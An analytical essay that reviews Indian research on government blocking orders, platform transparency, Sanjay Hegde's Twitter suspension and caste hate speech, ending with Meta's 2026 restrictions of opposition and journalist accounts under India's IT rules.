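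Sarkar and Grover believed that the 2015 judgment already obliged the government to try to reach the creator. Grover was more cautious in *Online Censorship*, a later CIS study written with Sehgal and reviewed by Sarkar. The blocking rules require officials to make reasonable efforts to identify "the person or intermediary" hosting the material, wording the Court had left unchanged. The study noted that the "or" lets officials contact only the company.

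Thakur's case shows that the government could block a site without hearing its owner. Sehgal and Grover's figures give some indication of how often this happens. In 2021 the government blocked 6,096 web addresses and 347 apps, while the committee that examines blocking requests held 39 hearings, or about one for every 165 items. MeitY kept no record of whether anyone affected had attended. A separate committee that reviews the orders had never reversed one. Sehgal and Grover also interviewed people whose content the government had blocked, and found that they had rarely had a chance to respond beforehand.

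The Delhi High Court eventually told MeitY to give Thakur a copy of the order and a hearing. When Sehgal and Grover wrote, the court had not yet issued a final ruling on the blocking rules.

The evidence from Kashmir is harder to interpret. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2019) collected two years of Indian requests to Twitter from Lumen, a public database of removal requests. Sarkar and Grover objected that these requests gave no proper reasons for removal, although the rules require written reasons. But officials may have recorded their reasons in a file and left them out of the requests. The collection was also incomplete, since Twitter doesn't send Lumen requests it is forbidden to share.

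### What companies disclose

If censorship orders are secret, companies' transparency reports are one of the few ways left to learn about them. In *Through the looking glass*, Sarkar, Suhan S and Grover (2019) examined the reports of platforms with many Indian users. They used measures from earlier projects to draw up a standard for what a company should publish about requests from Indian governments and courts, then compared each company's figures with it.

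They found that platforms disclosed very different information for India and the United States. Facebook sorted American legal requests into eight classes, such as search warrants and subpoenas, but did not classify Indian ones. Existing scorecards, such as the one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, were built around American law and would not reveal what was missing. A single total for "government requests" does not show whether an Indian order came under Section 69A or Section 79, which matters because the two involve different procedures and officials.

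### Hegde's suspension

*Platforms as Gatekeepers* also looks at what companies remove under their own rules. On 26 October 2019, Twitter suspended Sanjay Hegde, a senior Supreme Court lawyer, for posting a famous 1936 photograph of August Landmesser refusing to give the Nazi salute in a crowd. Twitter classed it as hateful imagery. The company lifted the suspension the next day, then suspended him again because he had quoted "Hang him", a poem by Gorakh Pandey protesting against the execution of two peasant revolutionaries. Sarkar and Grover thought neither post broke Twitter's rules on its face. They presumed algorithms had played a part, but had no direct evidence.

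Hegde complained to MeitY that Twitter had violated his constitutional right to free speech. In The Wire in December 2019, Sarkar explained that this claim was difficult because fundamental rights usually apply "vertically", protecting citizens against the state. Hegde was asking for his right to apply "horizontally", against a private company. A company can count as part of the state if the government dominates its functions, finances and administration, and Sarkar thought Twitter would probably fail that test.

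She was more interested in an American ruling that President Trump could not block critics from a Twitter account he used for official business. She didn't answer whether the company itself can remove people's messages from a part of its platform that is a public space. But she worried that a company barred from doing so might be unable to protect public officials from targeted harassment, and she returned to her earlier idea of an independent regulator.

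The courts did not answer it either. The US Supreme Court vacated the Trump ruling in 2021 because he had left office. Thapliyal's *Delhi High Court Closes Sanjay Hegde's Plea To Restore Twitter Account* (2024) reports that Twitter restored Hegde's account in January 2023. The Delhi High Court then closed the case in *Sanjay R Hegde versus The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology* (2024). Hegde had also asked for guidelines on censorship by social media companies, but Verdictum's *Account Restored* reports that this request lapsed because the government had since issued the 2021 rules.

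### The interviews and the recommendations

Sarkar and Grover used interviews to show that platforms also tolerate abuse. Journalists said they had been trolled from around the world for covering Asaram Bapu, a self-styled holy man convicted of rape. One activist said she expected abuse simply for being on social media. Other interviewees suspected hidden censorship. A student had seen the number of likes on a popular Facebook video fall. A journalist who could not upload material about protests over India's citizenship law blamed a ban on certain keywords.

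These last two accounts are weak evidence. Likes can disappear when a company deletes fake accounts, and uploads can fail for many reasons. Sarkar and Grover did not say how many people they had interviewed or how they chose them. They also cited stronger evidence, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which reported that Facebook officials had held back from acting on right-wing posts that broke the company's rules because they feared a backlash from the government or the ruling party. If so, the same fear could make a company remove too much when officials complain and too little when their supporters post abuse.

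Their recommendations cover both government orders and platforms' own decisions:

- The government should publish its orders restricting speech so that courts can examine them. Sarkar and Grover based this on *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India*, a 2020 Supreme Court case about restrictions in Kashmir, though they acknowledged that it did not concern Section 69A.
- Users should have grievance procedures and courts where they can challenge removals.
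- Someone independent should assess disputed content, and civil society groups should work on what counts as hate speech and disinformation.

The argument for publishing blocking orders is the strongest because it rests on how the blocking rules work and the Thakur case illustrates the result. Hegde's suspension supports a right of appeal, since even a company that rarely makes mistakes should have a way to correct them. But neither his case nor the interviews can show whether platforms usually get moderation wrong, or whether they more often remove too much than too little.

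### Caste and hate speech

The study of caste, *Online caste-hate speech* (Kain, Narayan, Sarkar and Grover, 2021), went further into abuse that stays online. Sarkar and her three co-authors, who all contributed equally, interviewed 12 scholars and activists from Dalit, Bahujan and Adivasi groups, the communities that the caste system has pushed to the bottom or excluded. They also read the hate-speech policies, reporting forms and transparency reports of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Clubhouse, an audio app.

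Interviewees described both open slurs and abuse that an outsider would miss. For example, "Pasmanda" is a political term for Dalit Muslims, and abusers change it to "pasanda", the name of a dish, so a filter would classify it as a word about food. Many interviewees had given up reporting abuse because nothing came of it, and some feared that a complaint would be used against them. One well-known user got a post removed only by telephoning Twitter's director of policy.

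Facebook launched in India in 2006 but did not list caste as a protected characteristic until August 2018. Twitter added it in January 2020, but its reporting form still didn't include caste when Kain and colleagues checked in 2021. Clubhouse users could report a room's title as casteist, although the app's guidelines didn't mention caste.

Kain and colleagues concluded that YouTube was also late to include caste in its policy, but their evidence is weak. The earliest archived copy they found of the policy page dates from November 2019 and already includes caste, so YouTube may have added it that month or years before.

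The interviews are good evidence of what caste abuse looks like and why people stop reporting it. They can't show how common it is, because Kain and colleagues deliberately chose people who were active online, many of them prominent. The researchers acknowledged that such a small group could not represent India's regions, and that they had not checked whether the abuse they quoted was illegal.

They asked companies to name caste in their rules, translate those rules into more Indian languages, add caste to reporting forms, hire people from the affected communities and publish separate enforcement figures for caste.

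### Can platforms remove less and more?

In 2019, Sarkar repeatedly warned that pressure on platforms would lead them to delete lawful speech. But in 2021, she and her co-authors wanted platforms to act on caste-hate speech, some of which might well be lawful because their definition includes attacks on dignity as well as incitement to violence.

The two positions are compatible because they differ in who is applying the pressure. She had earlier objected to the state making companies judge legality under threat of losing safe harbour, while the caste study recommends that companies enforce rules they have already written and involve people who understand the insults. In reply to the claim that hateful speech is best answered with more speech, Kain and colleagues argued that the abuse silences the people who would answer it. Several of their interviewees had closed their accounts or stopped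 posting.

A company told to catch disguised slurs will still sometimes make mistakes, such as deleting a Dalit activist's post that quotes one. The study reproduces a tweet urging people to report an anti-caste activist en masse, so the authors knew that people could use reporting tools against the users they were meant to protect. They asked for figures on appeals and restored posts because they were concerned that Facebook had put hate speech back up. They made no recommendation on notice or appeal for users whose posts were wrongly removed, a subject *Platforms as Gatekeepers* had at least partly covered.

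The Centre for Internet and Society's unsigned essay *Right to Exclusion, Government Spaces, and Speech* addresses the opposite danger. It argues that if Hegde had won, platforms could have removed only speech that the Constitution allows the state to restrict, so they might have had to keep spam and a lot of harmful misinformation. They would also have had to interpret constitutional law for every post, a burden like the one the Supreme Court had tried to lift in 2015. These problems are a good reason to prefer a right of appeal under the company's own rules to a constitutional right to stay on the platform.

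### The 2021 rules and the region

Sarkar returned to government control in *How (Not) to Regulate the Internet*, a Lawfare essay written with Raghav Ahooja, a law graduate. Ahooja and Sarkar (2021) compared India's 2021 rules with laws in Bangladesh, Pakistan, Nepal and Sri Lanka. The Indian rules also covered online news publishers and streaming services, though Ahooja and Sarkar argued that the Information Technology Act gave the government no power to regulate them. Complaints would go first to the publisher, then to an industry body registered with a ministry, and finally to a committee drawn from several ministries. This system was nearly the opposite of the independent regulator Sarkar had proposed.

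They used the term "censorship by proxy" for governments making companies block content on their behalf, which is cheaper than building a national firewall. They also argued that laws requiring this were splitting South Asia into separate "micro-internets". Their examples of governments blocking one another's news sites partly support this argument, though Bangladesh had blocked an Indian news outlet before it passed its Digital Security Act in 2018.

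Sarkar's author page at CIS shows that she posted the July 2021 item on media market risk ratings, but it doesn't show that she wrote the report.

### The restrictions of August 2026

On 6 August 2026, Meta restricted the Instagram accounts of the opposition Aam Aadmi Party, its leader Arvind Kejriwal and the fact-checker Mohammed Zubair. SFLC.in, an Indian legal group that works on digital rights, had also recorded restrictions on cartoonists and media organisations over the previous week. Meta attributed the restrictions to "legal requests". According to SFLC.in, many users learned little or nothing about the legal basis for the restrictions or how to challenge them.

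The complaint is similar to the one Sarkar and Grover made for Thakur, who learned of his block by chance. Several of these users at least received a message, but it told them very little. The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* reported that Instagram restricted posts by Scroll and The Hindu about people injured by pellet guns in Kashmir, and explained only that it was acting under India's IT rules. Scroll's post stayed up on Facebook and Threads, which Meta also owns.

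The legal route has also changed. In 2020, a large intermediary told Sarkar and Grover that the government usually preferred Section 69A, and they suspected this was because of its secrecy. SFLC.in says that most of the recent notices came under Section 79 through Sahyog, the portal that X Corp. has challenged in court. The confidentiality rule is part of the Section 69A procedure, so repealing it would no longer be enough.

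A Meta employee told reporters that the restricted posts had not broken Meta's guidelines, and that the company had to comply or lose safe harbour. Meta restricted more than 41,000 items in India in the second half of 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. Over half of those restrictions followed court orders that local police had submitted, so officials acting alone can't account for all of the increase, though the orders are of little use to users who never see them.

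Global Voices' *The tweets may flow* (2022) found that the government often cited "fake news" and disinformation as reasons for removals, and the International Bar Association's *Freedom of expression* (2025) adds preventing communal tension. Meta's report on 2025 lists defamation, incitement, fraud and AI-manipulated content among the grounds for removal. Earlier in 2026 the government had X withhold the Cockroach Janta Party's account on national security grounds, citing the Intelligence Bureau, but The Free Press Journal reports that the government dropped its objection once the case was in court.

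The government has said much less about why the orders should be secret. In its answer to Thakur, MeitY cited the confidentiality rule without defending it. A public list of blocked terrorist videos would help people find them, which is a reason for some secrecy but not for keeping an order from the person whose site it blocks.

People can get some of what Sarkar and Grover asked for by going to court after their content is blocked. In April 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered that a satirical X account called Dr Nimo Yadav be restored, but the disputed tweets stayed blocked until its operator could appear before the committee that reviews orders under Section 69A (Srivastava, 2026, *Delhi High Court Orders Dr Nimo Yadav X Account To Be Restored*). SFLC.in complains that Sahyog gives people affected by a Section 79 notice no such safeguard.
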